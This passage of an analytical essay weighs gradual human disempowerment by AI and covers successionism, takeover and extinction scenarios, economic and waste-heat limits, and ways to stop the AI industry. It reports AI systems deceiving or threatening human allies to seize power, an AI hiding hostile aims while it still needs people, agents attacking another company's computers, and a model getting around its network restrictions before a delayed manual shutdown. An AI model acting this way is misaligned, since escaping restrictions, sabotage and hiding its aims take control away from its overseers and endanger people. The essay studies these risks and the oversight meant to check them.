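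Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a competition between ideas. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, but if AI systems could pass it on, it might survive however much harm it did. They give a small example of a cultural pattern that AI already helps to spread. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became moody and manipulative and called itself Sydney. People posted the conversations online, the text ended up in the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out the same personality in models from other companies.

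The most original part of the paper is about what happens when people use one institution to repair another. If wages collapsed, a government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for their living just as it stopped depending on them for revenue. A government could also protect people from manipulative AI by controlling what AI systems tell them, but that would give it great power over what people believe. Meanwhile, companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Kulveit has since compared the usual replies to a shell game, in which economists expect politics to solve the problem and political experts expect culture or the economy to solve it.

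The history is more mixed than this argument suggests. Norway stayed democratic after it became rich from oil because it was already a democracy. Rich countries also spend a great deal on pensioners, most of whom no longer work but many of whom vote. So institutions can keep serving people they don't need, at least while those people live among millions of workers they do need. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of the paper but also doubts that taxation matters much. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he gives more weight to people's ability to rebel or refuse to work, which he expects to disappear as well.

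People can depend on AI without losing power to it. Airline passengers depend completely on the pilot, but they can change airlines and vote for stricter safety rules. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), handing decisions to AI becomes an existential danger only if people permanently lose the ability to change its goals, its rules and who is in charge.

### Would anybody have to collude?

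The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but was far from convinced. In his Marginal Revolution post *Gradual Empowerment?*, he asked when humans had ever been in control. He pointed out that any single person already has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against them, yet societies hardly ever unite against anyone except serious criminals. He thought AI systems in China were unlikely to conspire with AI systems in America, and noted that rich people rarely conspire with one another. Developers were already copying the Chinese company DeepSeek's models cheaply, so Cowen expected many people to own AI, with "checks and balances forever".

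Kulveit and colleagues had already written that their scenario needs no coordinated attempt to seize power. It is enough for companies, governments and individuals each to use AI because it is useful. Mowshowitz, who is not one of the authors, replied to Cowen that AI systems in this scenario coordinate no more than people do today, and that the problem is that people can't coordinate to limit AI. He thought Cowen was also wrong to assume that a human owner would control each AI system, because supervision is slow and owners who let their systems act alone would outcompete those who didn't.

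Cowen's argument about collusion misses the point. Britain's mill owners ruined the handloom weavers without colluding to do so. Each mill bought power looms for its own reasons, and cloth became too cheap for the weavers to make a living. Cowen's argument about ownership is better. If many people own AI systems that do what they ask, humans keep a lot of power, and Mowshowitz has to explain why the owners would never take back control.

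*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes this objection further, arguing that without misaligned AI, it is hard to see how the leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies could lose their power. Governments could still stop caring about citizens whose work has no value, as *Gradual Disempowerment* claims, but the result would be a small group of people with enormous power. Kulveit, however, thinks his argument works even if AI systems do roughly what their developers want, and that it doesn't end with a few people in charge. He argues that by the time AI is more capable than people, weaker AI will already have changed the companies and governments that decide what the more capable AI should do.

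This disagreement matters because rule by a few hundred people would be terrible for almost everyone else, but somebody could still redirect the industry, and others might one day replace those rulers. The paper makes a good case that ordinary people could lose most of their influence, but a much weaker case that the people at the top would lose theirs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that gradual scenarios all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people slowly lose power. That is a lot to assume, because if millions of people lost their jobs and their say in politics, many would strike, riot or vote for anyone who promised to stop AI. The industry would probably still need millions of workers, as well as power lines and factories that people could block. This is the best of the recent objections, because a gradual process gives people time to resist while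 the industry still depends on them.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* makes nearly the opposite criticism, that the paper overrates today's institutions. People can correct an institution only if they notice that it is failing them and agree on what to do. If misinformation has already damaged their ability to do this, resistance might come too late or aim at the wrong target. Both criticisms could be right, because people could be angry enough to disrupt the AI industry but too confused to fix it.

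A formal argument published in November defends the paper's central claim. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), what AI gains from trading with people falls to zero as it stops depending on them. Institutions such as laws and contracts can protect people only while

dependence on people + cost of conflict > share that people need

The arrangement holds as long as AI would lose more by breaking it than people need. Suppose AI would lose 30 per cent of its output without people and another 10 per cent in a conflict, and people need 25 per cent. The arrangement holds, because 40 is more than 25. If AI would lose only 5 per cent without people, its total loss falls to 15 per cent and the arrangement breaks down.

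This describes how AI that doesn't care about people would behave, not how likely such AI is. Even such AI might still have a reason to avoid conflict. If the economy grew a hundredfold, people might need well under 1 per cent of it, and even a cheap conflict could cost AI more than that. An AI industry that could win at almost no cost would not have this reason to hold back.

### People who accept being replaced

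All these explanations assume that nobody wants the industry to leave people behind, but Critch thinks some people don't mind. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), he predicted that 1 to 10 per cent of people would knowingly tolerate an economy that was pushing humanity out. They would gain power from it until machines replaced them too. He calls their attitude successionism, meaning that they expect machines to replace humanity within our lifetimes and accept it.

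He lists several motives. Some people care more about their own goals, or their group's, than about everyone else's survival. Some never look beyond the next few years, and some think humanity is so harmful that it deserves to end. Others would sacrifice humanity to create something better, love an AI companion more than other people, or see AI systems as humanity's children. People with these different motives could still work together. Their AI systems could be perfectly obedient, so research on making AI obey would not solve this problem.

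Critch estimates from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, feel this way. This is weak evidence, because the people who talk to him about extinction are not a random sample of developers, let alone of humanity. Telling a colleague that humanity doesn't deserve to survive is also very different from helping to end it. Some prominent researchers hold a milder view. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it, though succession doesn't have to mean extinction.

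Successionism could become more common as AI improves. A contributor to the discussion *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* imagines someone who finds an AI system so compassionate and intelligent that they treat it as their descendant instead of having children. This person would be acting out of ordinary affection, without any theory about the future. But they would be choosing only for themselves, and most parents would presumably choose differently.

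A small group could gain control only if its wealth grew much faster than everyone else's. Suppose successionists own 1 per cent of the world's wealth, reinvest 99 per cent of their income and earn the same rate of return as everyone else. If other people reinvest 20 per cent, roughly what Americans do now, the successionists would own half of everything after their wealth had doubled about eight times. That would take 13 doublings if the others reinvest half their income, and about 164 if they reinvest 95 per cent, but the Earth's resources would run out long before 164 doublings. Critch's minority is therefore dangerous mainly if the majority keeps spending most of its income while machines multiply.

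The majority also has other ways to stop a minority. One reader, commenting on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the version of Critch's post on the forum LessWrong, argued that most wealth and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. The harder task would be to convince them that extinction was coming and to agree on what to do. AI could help with both, and there would be time to use that help if the process took years.

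Critch nevertheless considers this route the most likely. In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, he estimated a chance of about 35 per cent that people lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result, and another 50 per cent that they die out more slowly by gradually handing the Earth to machines. That leaves a 15 per cent chance that humanity survives.

| Route to extinction | Chance | When it would become unavoidable | Last deaths |
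|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of an early AGI | 35 per cent | 28 points of this before 2030 | Before 2040 |
| Gradual replacement by an economy of machines | 50 per cent | 40 points of this between 2030 and 2040 | Between 2040 and 2050 |

Critch's post gives 40 per cent for gradual replacement in the 2030s, but he quotes it as 44 in a comment on LessWrong. He describes the figure as 80 per cent of 50 per cent, which is 40, so 44 is probably left over from an earlier draft. He also says in the comment that the two routes don't overlap. If people lost control of an AGI and it then built an economy without them, he would count that as loss of control.

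Critch thinks humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving the first danger, and his 50 per cent comes on top of the 35 per cent chance that it doesn't. His figures therefore imply that even if people control the first AGI systems, humanity has about a 77 per cent chance (50/65) of dying out afterwards.

The post contains no calculation that leads from a successionist minority to these numbers. In the 2021 exchange, Critch gave at least a 10 per cent chance this century to extinction through a race between cultures that each loosened their control over technology, and at most about a 3 per cent chance to a single AI system taking over the world. These events are not exactly the same as those in the 2024 post, and the 10 per cent was only a lower limit, but his estimates for both kinds of disaster appear to have risen enormously in three years. They show how worried one well-informed researcher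 is, but they are not measurements of the risk.

### Who wants people kept in charge

Customers are one of several groups with reasons to resist, because they often prefer to deal with people. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, but a year later it was recruiting people again because service quality had suffered. Millions watch human chess players even though computers play far better. But customers see only the last step in the supply chain. Somebody may insist on a human therapist, but hardly anyone asks who mined the copper in their phone. Customers can therefore protect many jobs in Critch's human economy but very few in mining, power or chipmaking, where an AI industry would become independent.

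Workers can resist automation as long as companies need them. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike in 2024, and their new contract keeps fully automated terminals out of those ports. They won because ships could not unload without them, which fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues.

Regulators can require a human role even where machines could do without one. Large passenger planes still need two pilots, although the autopilot does most of the flying. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them. Such rules don't guarantee that the person pays attention. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone.

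Voters can make regulators act. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for making AI agents answerable for the harm they cause, responds to the worry about gradual disempowerment by pointing out that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Public interest is growing. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an Anthropic researcher's resignation post in September set off an online panic, as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, or more. But the episode also supports Critch, because many of the people who give those odds work at companies that are still building AI.

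Owners have the strongest reason to keep control, because they would lose their profits if they lost it. Christiano is probably right that they would not give it up lightly. But they need control only over their own companies and have no particular reason to care whether other people lose control, so their interest protects ordinary people much less than it protects the owners.

Share trading is an example of these pressures. Competition drove trading firms to hand their decisions to programs that buy and sell far faster than a person can follow. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. No firm could safely have slowed down on its own, but regulators then made the exchanges pause trading in any share whose price moved too far too fast. Trading stayed automated, but people regained a way to interrupt it. This was possible because the rules applied to every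 trader in the market, whereas no single regulator covers all the mines, chip factories and data centres of the AI industry.

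## Would an independent AI industry be dangerous?

It is unclear how much of the danger comes from independence itself. An AI industry could become independent without harming anyone, and AI could cause a catastrophe while the industry still needed millions of people.

### An AI that acted too soon

In 2022 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dying at once. AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI, replied, as Cotra does, that an AI system that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself too. Even if it kept the power on, its processors would last only about five to seven years. Robots with good hands would not solve the problem, because making chips also takes skills that very few people have.

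AI Impacts considered several ways around this. An AI could practise all the necessary jobs beforehand, but people would notice it running its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. It could persuade or force skilled workers to help, but it would need the right people in many countries. An AI might not care about surviving, but then it would have less reason to kill everyone, because the usual argument that AI would seize power assumes it has long-term goals.

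Several people who commented on the LessWrong version of the post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI), thought a capable AI would not make the obvious mistake of killing people it still needed. One expected that the cheapest route to self-sufficiency would keep some people working, perhaps for several generations. A reader who replied to AI Impacts directly complained that the post never considers the problem from the AI's side, and suggested imagining what the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company could do to help AI run without people. That person could stock up on processors, order a private power station and pay for repair robots, and every purchase would look like ordinary business.

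The critics are right about a patient AI. The argument works better for a hasty one, but a hasty AI could do terrible harm before it failed. One commenter compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In 2023, somebody instructed a program called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. In the commenter's example, a successor to ChaosGPT plays the part of an evil AI and seizes a large share of the world's computers and power. Its machines later need repairs, and nobody is available to make them.

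In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND describes his team's attempt to work out how AI could deliberately kill everyone. Nuclear war would probably not be enough, because the world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone or ruin all the farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. A combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to find communities that had isolated themselves. The team therefore concluded that AI could cause extinction only if it could keep operating without human support.

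One of the team's own methods may be an exception. A few hundred million tons of certain greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, would make all of Earth too hot to live on. These gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would keep warming the planet even if the AI that released them had stopped working. But making that much gas would take a large chemical industry, which would be hard to hide.

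### Ruling people it still needs

AI systems would not have to kill everyone to take control. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* counts enslavement and confinement as defeat, as well as death. It argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they acted together. They could pay, deceive or threaten human allies, who would buy land and computers for them. Cotra also thinks AI systems could hold on to power while people still did essential physical work for them.

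People have conquered and ruled populations they depended on. Around 1900, about 1,000 officials of the Indian Civil Service and some 70,000 British soldiers, with the help of many more Indian soldiers and clerks, governed nearly 300 million people whose taxes and labour they needed. Indians later used that dependence against the British by refusing to pay taxes or buy British cloth, which helped to end British rule in 1947.

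The same difference would matter with AI. If AI systems ruled through human workers, the workers could bring them down by stopping work, but self-sufficient systems would not have that weakness. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, argues that people who lost control would probably never regain it, so an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

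*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells a story in which the law forbids the most capable AI systems to act in public, so they run companies through human employees who carry out their instructions. Two of the systems then seize the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of people side with them and win the war that follows. The survivors live pleasantly under AI rule but cannot find out that their rulers are building an economy that doesn't need humans. When it is finished, the AI systems use the living world, including people, as raw material.

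Critch and Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, also describe a catastrophe that doesn't require an independent AI industry. In it, people who want humanity to die out use AI to rehearse a worldwide attack in a detailed simulation, correct every mistake, and then carry it out. The AI is only their tool and doesn't have to keep running after they die.

Independence is therefore not necessary for human extinction or an AI takeover. It matters most for AI systems whose goal is to survive without people, and it would make a takeover much harder to reverse.

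### Heat and land

An industry could also harm people unintentionally, simply by growing. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. The world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts), according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Spread over the Earth's surface, this heat amounts to about 0.04 watts per square metre, and *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives the same figure. This is far less than the 2.7 watts per square metre that people add in other ways, mainly through greenhouse gases.

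But seven doublings would multiply the world's energy use by 128, from roughly 20 terawatts to about 2,600, or 5 watts for every square metre of the planet. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by about 3°C, according to Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the 2021 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

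The table gives two rough estimates of the eventual warming. The lower one uses Balbi and Lingam's formula, which leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. The higher one assumes that waste heat warms the planet as much as the same amount of energy trapped by carbon dioxide.

| Doublings of energy use | Energy use | Heat per square metre | Warming without feedbacks | Warming scaled from carbon dioxide |
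|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 640 terawatts | 1.3 watts | 0.4°C | 1°C |
| 7 | 2,560 terawatts | 5 watts | 1.5°C | 4°C |
| 8 | 5,120 terawatts | 10 watts | 3°C | 8°C |
| 9 | 10,240 terawatts | 20 watts | 6°C | 15°C |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of 6°C could make ecosystems collapse worldwide, and that 12°C could make large regions uninhabitable for mammals, including people. The oceans, which have absorbed about 91 per cent of the extra heat so far, would delay the warming. An industry that doubled every year could therefore commit the planet to dangerous warming before people felt much of it.

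More efficient machines would not help for long. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate the time left before energy use reaches a limit as

t = k/r

Here r is the growth rate, and k is roughly the natural logarithm of the limit divided by current use. For seven doublings, k is about 4.9. At 15 per cent a year, the recent growth rate for data centres, energy use would reach 2,600 terawatts in about 32 years. Making everything with a tenth of the energy would add only 15 years. At 1.7 per cent, the rate at which the world's energy supply grew in 2025, reaching the limit would take about 285 years. Data centres use a small share of the world's energy, so the 32-year figure applies only if the rest of the economy starts growing as fast as they do.

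The calculation changes if the energy comes from sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, because that sunlight becomes heat with or without a panel. But panels are usually darker than the ground, so they absorb some light that would have been reflected back into space. Balbi and Lingam find that in an ideal case the added heat is about 30 per cent of the power. Real panels can add more. Desert sand reflects about 35 per cent of sunlight and a panel about 10 per cent, so for every 100 units of sunlight, a panel in the desert adds about 25 units of heat while supplying about 20 of electricity.

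Solar power also takes up land. At an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, panels that convert a fifth of it would have to cover 64 million square kilometres to supply 2,600 terawatts. All the world's farmland, including pasture, covers about 48 million. The industry could put panels in orbit, but beaming the power down would add heat that the Earth would not otherwise receive. To avoid both problems, it would have to move its factories into space too.

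People could run short of food well before that. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of an accidental catastrophe, solar panels and other infrastructure for machines become more profitable than farming in one region after another. Pollution that doesn't affect machines gets worse. People protest, but by then robots are the main producers, consumers and voters. Most people starve within a few years of the end of farming.

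The story moves very fast, but the economic pressure to replace farms with solar panels already exists. A hectare of panels in a sunny place can produce electricity worth about $24,000 a year, while an excellent hectare of wheat earns about $2,000. Panels cost far more to install than wheat does to plant, but American solar developers still often offer landowners several times the rent that farmers pay. Farms survive because demand for electricity is limited. An industry that kept doubling would remove that limit. Food prices would rise too, which would keep some land in farming as long as people could pay.

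Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but control a shrinking share of what the economy does, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich. The economy could grow a great deal before relative disempowerment became absolute. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use also grew tenfold, waste heat would reach only 0.4 watts per square metre. People could therefore have far more than they do now without overheating the planet, provided somebody could stop the growth at that point. The industry might slow down by itself because its chips need cooling, but it could probably tolerate much more heat than people or wheat.

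### Rulers who don't need their citizens

People could lose their political influence much earlier. Binder compares citizens with horses, which pulled ploughs and carried soldiers until engines replaced them, and writes that "full automation could make every state a petrostate". Like Kulveit and colleagues, Binder thinks governments could ignore citizens whose taxes or military service they no longer needed, as many rulers who live on oil money already do.

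Some oil states treat their people much better than others. Qatar pays for its citizens' health care and schooling and charges them no income tax, but they cannot vote out their ruler. Oil made Equatorial Guinea one of the richest countries in Africa by GDP per person, while most of its people stayed poor. Rulers who don't need their citizens can be generous or cruel, and the citizens have little say in how they are treated.

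Even these rulers need soldiers, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but the commanders of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Drones would carry out such an order unless somebody had designed them not to.

Automation could also let a small country with enough machines outgun a far more populous one, because an automated economy would need no workers to make weapons and few soldiers to use them. Binder notes that if production doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the output. Governments would therefore have a strong reason not to slow down, even if their own citizens asked them to.

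By itself, this is not a global threat as defined at the start, because a dictator with a robot army is still a human who could change course. But it would remove one of the main checks on a ruler who took reckless risks with everyone's lives, and leave most people unable to object if the ruler then lost control of the machines.

### Self-sufficient armies and companies

In Critch and Tsimerman's story about war, robots and cheap solar power let each country mine, farm and manufacture for itself, so trade shrinks and governments come to see one another as expendable. They replace soldiers with millions of drones programmed to strike back when an enemy crosses a fixed line, and leaders tighten the rules to look tough. One small breach then triggers a counterattack that breaches another line, and leaders who try to stop the fighting look weak. The machines keep fighting as people die, and the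 war eventually kills almost everyone.

Trade is a weaker protection against war than the story suggests. Germany was one of Britain's largest customers in 1914, and the two countries went to war anyway. Automatic retaliation would also be dangerous whether or not the countries could supply themselves. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a computer warning of approaching American missiles and correctly judged it to be false. An automatic system could have responded to that warning by starting a war, even though every factory still needed workers.

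Independence would also make such a war worse because the war could last longer. Armies normally run out of shells, fuel and recruits, but if robots ran the mines and arms factories, the fighting could go on after the people who started it were dead. This would also remove one of the obstacles RAND identified, since the machines could keep looking for survivors.

In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, governments and robotics companies fight each other. By 2029, the companies' robots can mine and manufacture everything needed to build more robots. Politicians split along party lines over whether to restrain the companies, and pass no laws. Employees start to trust their companies more than their countries to protect them. One company shoots down foreign spy drones, attacks the country that sent them, and secretly launches a cyberattack on its own government to distract from what it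 has done. The government finds out and sends in the military. Other companies become afraid, and fighting breaks out in many countries. Finally, a company develops a pathogen and a vaccine for its own staff, releases the pathogen, and tries to use the vaccine to bargain for their safety. The bargaining fails and most people die.

The dates are very unlikely, since hardly any of this year's humanoid robots do industrial work. Critch and Tsimerman present their stories as avoidable possibilities, to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone. It is more plausible than it sounds that a government would tolerate an armed company. The East India Company had an army of about 260,000 in 1803, roughly twice the size of Britain's. But Parliament could take away its power in 1858 because the company held a government charter and had relied on government loans. A company that supplied itself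 would be harder to control.

The pathogen is the part of the story that least requires independence, because a company with a good laboratory could make one while still buying its steel and electricity from others. But a company that killed most of its customers and suppliers would normally ruin itself. Self-sufficiency would remove that reason for restraint, but other reasons would remain, such as employees' concern for their families outside the company's protection.

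### What people could still sell

Many economists would doubt that people could end up with nothing to offer. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in the goods it gives up least to make.

| | Parts made in a day | Meals grown in a day | Parts given up for each meal |
|---|---|---|---|
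| Person | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Robot | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |

The robot is better at both jobs, but the person gives up more parts to grow a meal than the robot does, so the person should make parts and trade them for food. If a meal trades for 2.5 parts, a day's work gets the person 1.6 meals, 60 per cent more than they could grow. The robot's owner gains too, receiving 4 parts for meals the robot can grow in the time it would take to make 3.2.

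But the person needs three meals a day. The owner would not accept fewer than 2 parts per meal, so the person could earn at most two meals. Both sides gain from the trade, but the person still starves. If the person owned good land, they could grow enough to eat, so the outcome depends more on who owns the land than on who is good at what.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the argument for a whole economy. Total output is

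Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, where a + b + c = 1

A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is equipment and buildings, and W is land, which nobody can increase by investing. AI that can do any job counts as labour, so making more of it has the same effect on wages as adding workers. With illustrative values of 0.6 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.1 for c, multiplying labour by 128 with everything else unchanged would reduce wages by 86 per cent. If equipment also grew 128-fold, wages would fall by only 38 per cent, and a 62 per cent improvement in technology would cancel the fall.

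The speed of the change therefore matters. Barnett thinks rapid invention could keep wages up for many years, but will eventually slow as it approaches physical limits. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. People would not necessarily go hungry, because they could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

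The history of horses suggests that having something to offer isn't enough to secure a living. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for pleasure, but keep far fewer of them than before the car. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless* notes that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone gets paid, and that about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today.

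The comparison with horses has limits, because people can own shares and vote. Robots may also stay expensive. In a LessWrong discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one reader objected that AI could create its own cheap workers. Another replied that robots need materials and are unlikely to cost less than low-paid service staff, and that customers sometimes prefer a human. That could protect wages for a long time, but only until machines became cheap, as they would in an industrial explosion.

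### Property and loyal machines

If people couldn't live on wages, they could live on what they owned, as long as the law protected it. Machines that traded with one another might also have reason to support such laws. A mining company run by AI would need assurance that nobody would take its ore, and that assurance might weaken if other owners lost their land. Seizing people's property could therefore frighten every investor in the system.

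This protection is real, but it can be selective. In the 1830s the United States carefully protected settlers' property while it drove the Cherokee from their land, even though the Supreme Court had upheld the Cherokee's rights against the state of Georgia. The settlers did not conclude that their own farms were in danger. Machines could similarly keep strict rules among themselves and exclude people. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments have seized property and revoked rights even while they relied on human labour.

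Eight billion people need about 0.8 terawatts of food energy. That is 0.03 per cent of 2,600 terawatts, so an industry with that much power could spare it. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI with goals unrelated to human welfare would have no reason to leave even that much alone, because it could use both the sun and the living world. It also argues that people who had built one superintelligent AI might build another, which the existing AI would want to prevent. An independent industry would probably worry less about rivals, since it would control the chip factories. The first argument still applies unless the machines care about people at least a little, or somebody makes them behave as if they did.

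If the machines did what their owners wanted, they would not need to care about human survival themselves, because their owners need air and food. Christiano's argument that keeping people alive would take very few resources applies here too. But heat and pollution spread beyond the company that produces them. Suppose 100 companies each own 1 per cent of the industry and all their AI systems are perfectly loyal. If one company stops growing, it reduces future heat by about 1 per cent at most and falls behind its rivals, so even a loyal AI could advise it to keep growing.

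Countries have solved this kind of problem before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But it helped that a few companies made most of those chemicals, substitutes were available, and every government could inspect its own factories. Loyal AI would help governments reach a similar agreement about heat or land, but only if they could still enforce it.

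### Would something else happen first?

The strongest reason to doubt these slower dangers is that AI able to run a whole industry alone would probably have been able to kill people more directly for some time. Designing a pathogen takes scientific skill and a laboratory, while independence also takes mines, power stations, chip factories and millions of robots. One reader argued to Critch that if people hadn't solved the problem of controlling AI, something faster would kill everyone first, and asked how a machine economy could cause human extinction if they had solved it.

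Critch agreed about extinctions that finish within the next ten years, but he thinks the slower route could take until 2050 and would result from what successionists do with obedient machines. This answer is consistent, but it requires an unusual situation. For a decade or more, people would have to stop every AI system and every terrorist from using a quicker method while failing to stop a slower process that they could see happening.

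That combination is possible, because governments are often better at dealing with sudden attacks than with gradual harm. Countries that would never allow a terrorist to release a pathogen have failed for decades to stop climate change. Still, a world that had survived so long with dangerous AI would probably have good safeguards and fairly trustworthy systems, which should make the slow route less likely too.

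An important exception is an AI system that wanted to get rid of people but understood that it still needed them. It would behave well as long as it needed them, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do once the robots could keep its power on.

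## Could people stop it or keep it dependent?

People's control over the AI industry depends on how much each needs the other. As long as the industry needs engineers, electricity and permits, the people who supply these can stop it by refusing. But refusing does more harm as hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on AI. Microsoft, for example, could not last a month without its staff. But few governments could get through a month without its software, so none would shut the company down, though many have taken it to court.

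People could therefore lose control of an AI industry even while it still employed millions of them. They could also keep control of one that needed no workers, as long as they could live without it and held something it needed and could not replace.

### Who could stop it today

People now have at least five ways to stop or slow the AI industry, and different people hold each one.

| Lever | Who holds it | How soon it would hurt | What would weaken it |
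|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Utilities, grid operators, governments | Hours to days | Data centres with their own power stations |
| Chips | A few manufacturers and the governments that license their exports | Years | Chip factories in more countries, stockpiles |
| Money | Boards, shareholders, lenders | Months | Profits big enough to pay for growth |
| Licences and lawsuits | Governments and courts | Days to years | Companies that move abroad or become too important to punish |
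| Force | Governments with police and armies | Hours | Armed robots, hidden or well-defended sites |

Governments have already restricted data centres' access to power, though to protect the grid and not to control AI. A 2025 Texas law requires large new data centres to let the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. In Ireland, where data centres use about a fifth of the electricity, the grid operator in effect stopped approving new ones around Dublin for several years. A company that burns gas beside its data centre doesn't depend on the grid operator, but it still depends on whoever runs the pipeline. It would depend on neither if it used its own solar panels and batteries instead.

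Cutting off chips would work more slowly. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced lithography machines to China, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable such machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Without new machines and spare parts, chip production would eventually falter. But processors already in data centres would keep running for years, so a cutoff would limit the industry's growth much more than its current operation.

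Governments can also act through the law, sometimes quickly. According to Binder, the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release. Courts take longer, but California has sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general says showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

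Force would still work as a last resort, because a large data centre is easy to find and hard to move. In Critch's production web scenario, people wait until the factories are too well defended. A government could act sooner, but it would have to be willing to destroy something its own economy was using.

All five levers act on buildings and companies, so they are much less useful against an AI model that has escaped onto other people's computers. Amodei warned in September that misaligned agents could, within six to twelve months, build lasting networks of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

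### What happened when OpenAI tried to stop

In 2026 AI companies had to stop some of their own systems, which tested their ability to do so. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a task that did not require it. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also extended its monitoring, which added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had temporarily paused some advanced training too.

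On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got around the restrictions on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. It used a gap in the settings of the system that looks up internet addresses, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert, which an employee acknowledged. But the run did not stop automatically, as it should have, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

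In November the company announced Control Room, a system meant to prevent this kind of delay. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets an identification number, and the software running a model needs Control Room's permission for that number before the model can produce output for the job. To stop a job, a monitoring system tells Control Room to refuse its number, and the model can produce nothing more for that job. This takes up to 35 seconds because the software reuses recent permissions for a short time instead of checking every request.

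This design is much better than asking a program to stop, because it doesn't depend on the research job obeying and, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, all the connected models stop if Control Room itself breaks down. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody or something decides to intervene. In September, people seem to have spent most of the two and a half hours working out what had happened and what to do. Control Room also works only on computers that OpenAI runs, so it could not stop a stolen copy running elsewhere.

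OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats stopping a model as one of several layers of protection, alongside keeping it in a sealed test environment, training it to behave well and monitoring what it does. That autumn, the test environment did not stay sealed but the monitoring worked, which supports using several layers.

They also show that a company can stop for a while and survive. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it paused anyway. But it stopped work on future models, which its customers had never used. Switching off the models that people already rely on would be much harder.

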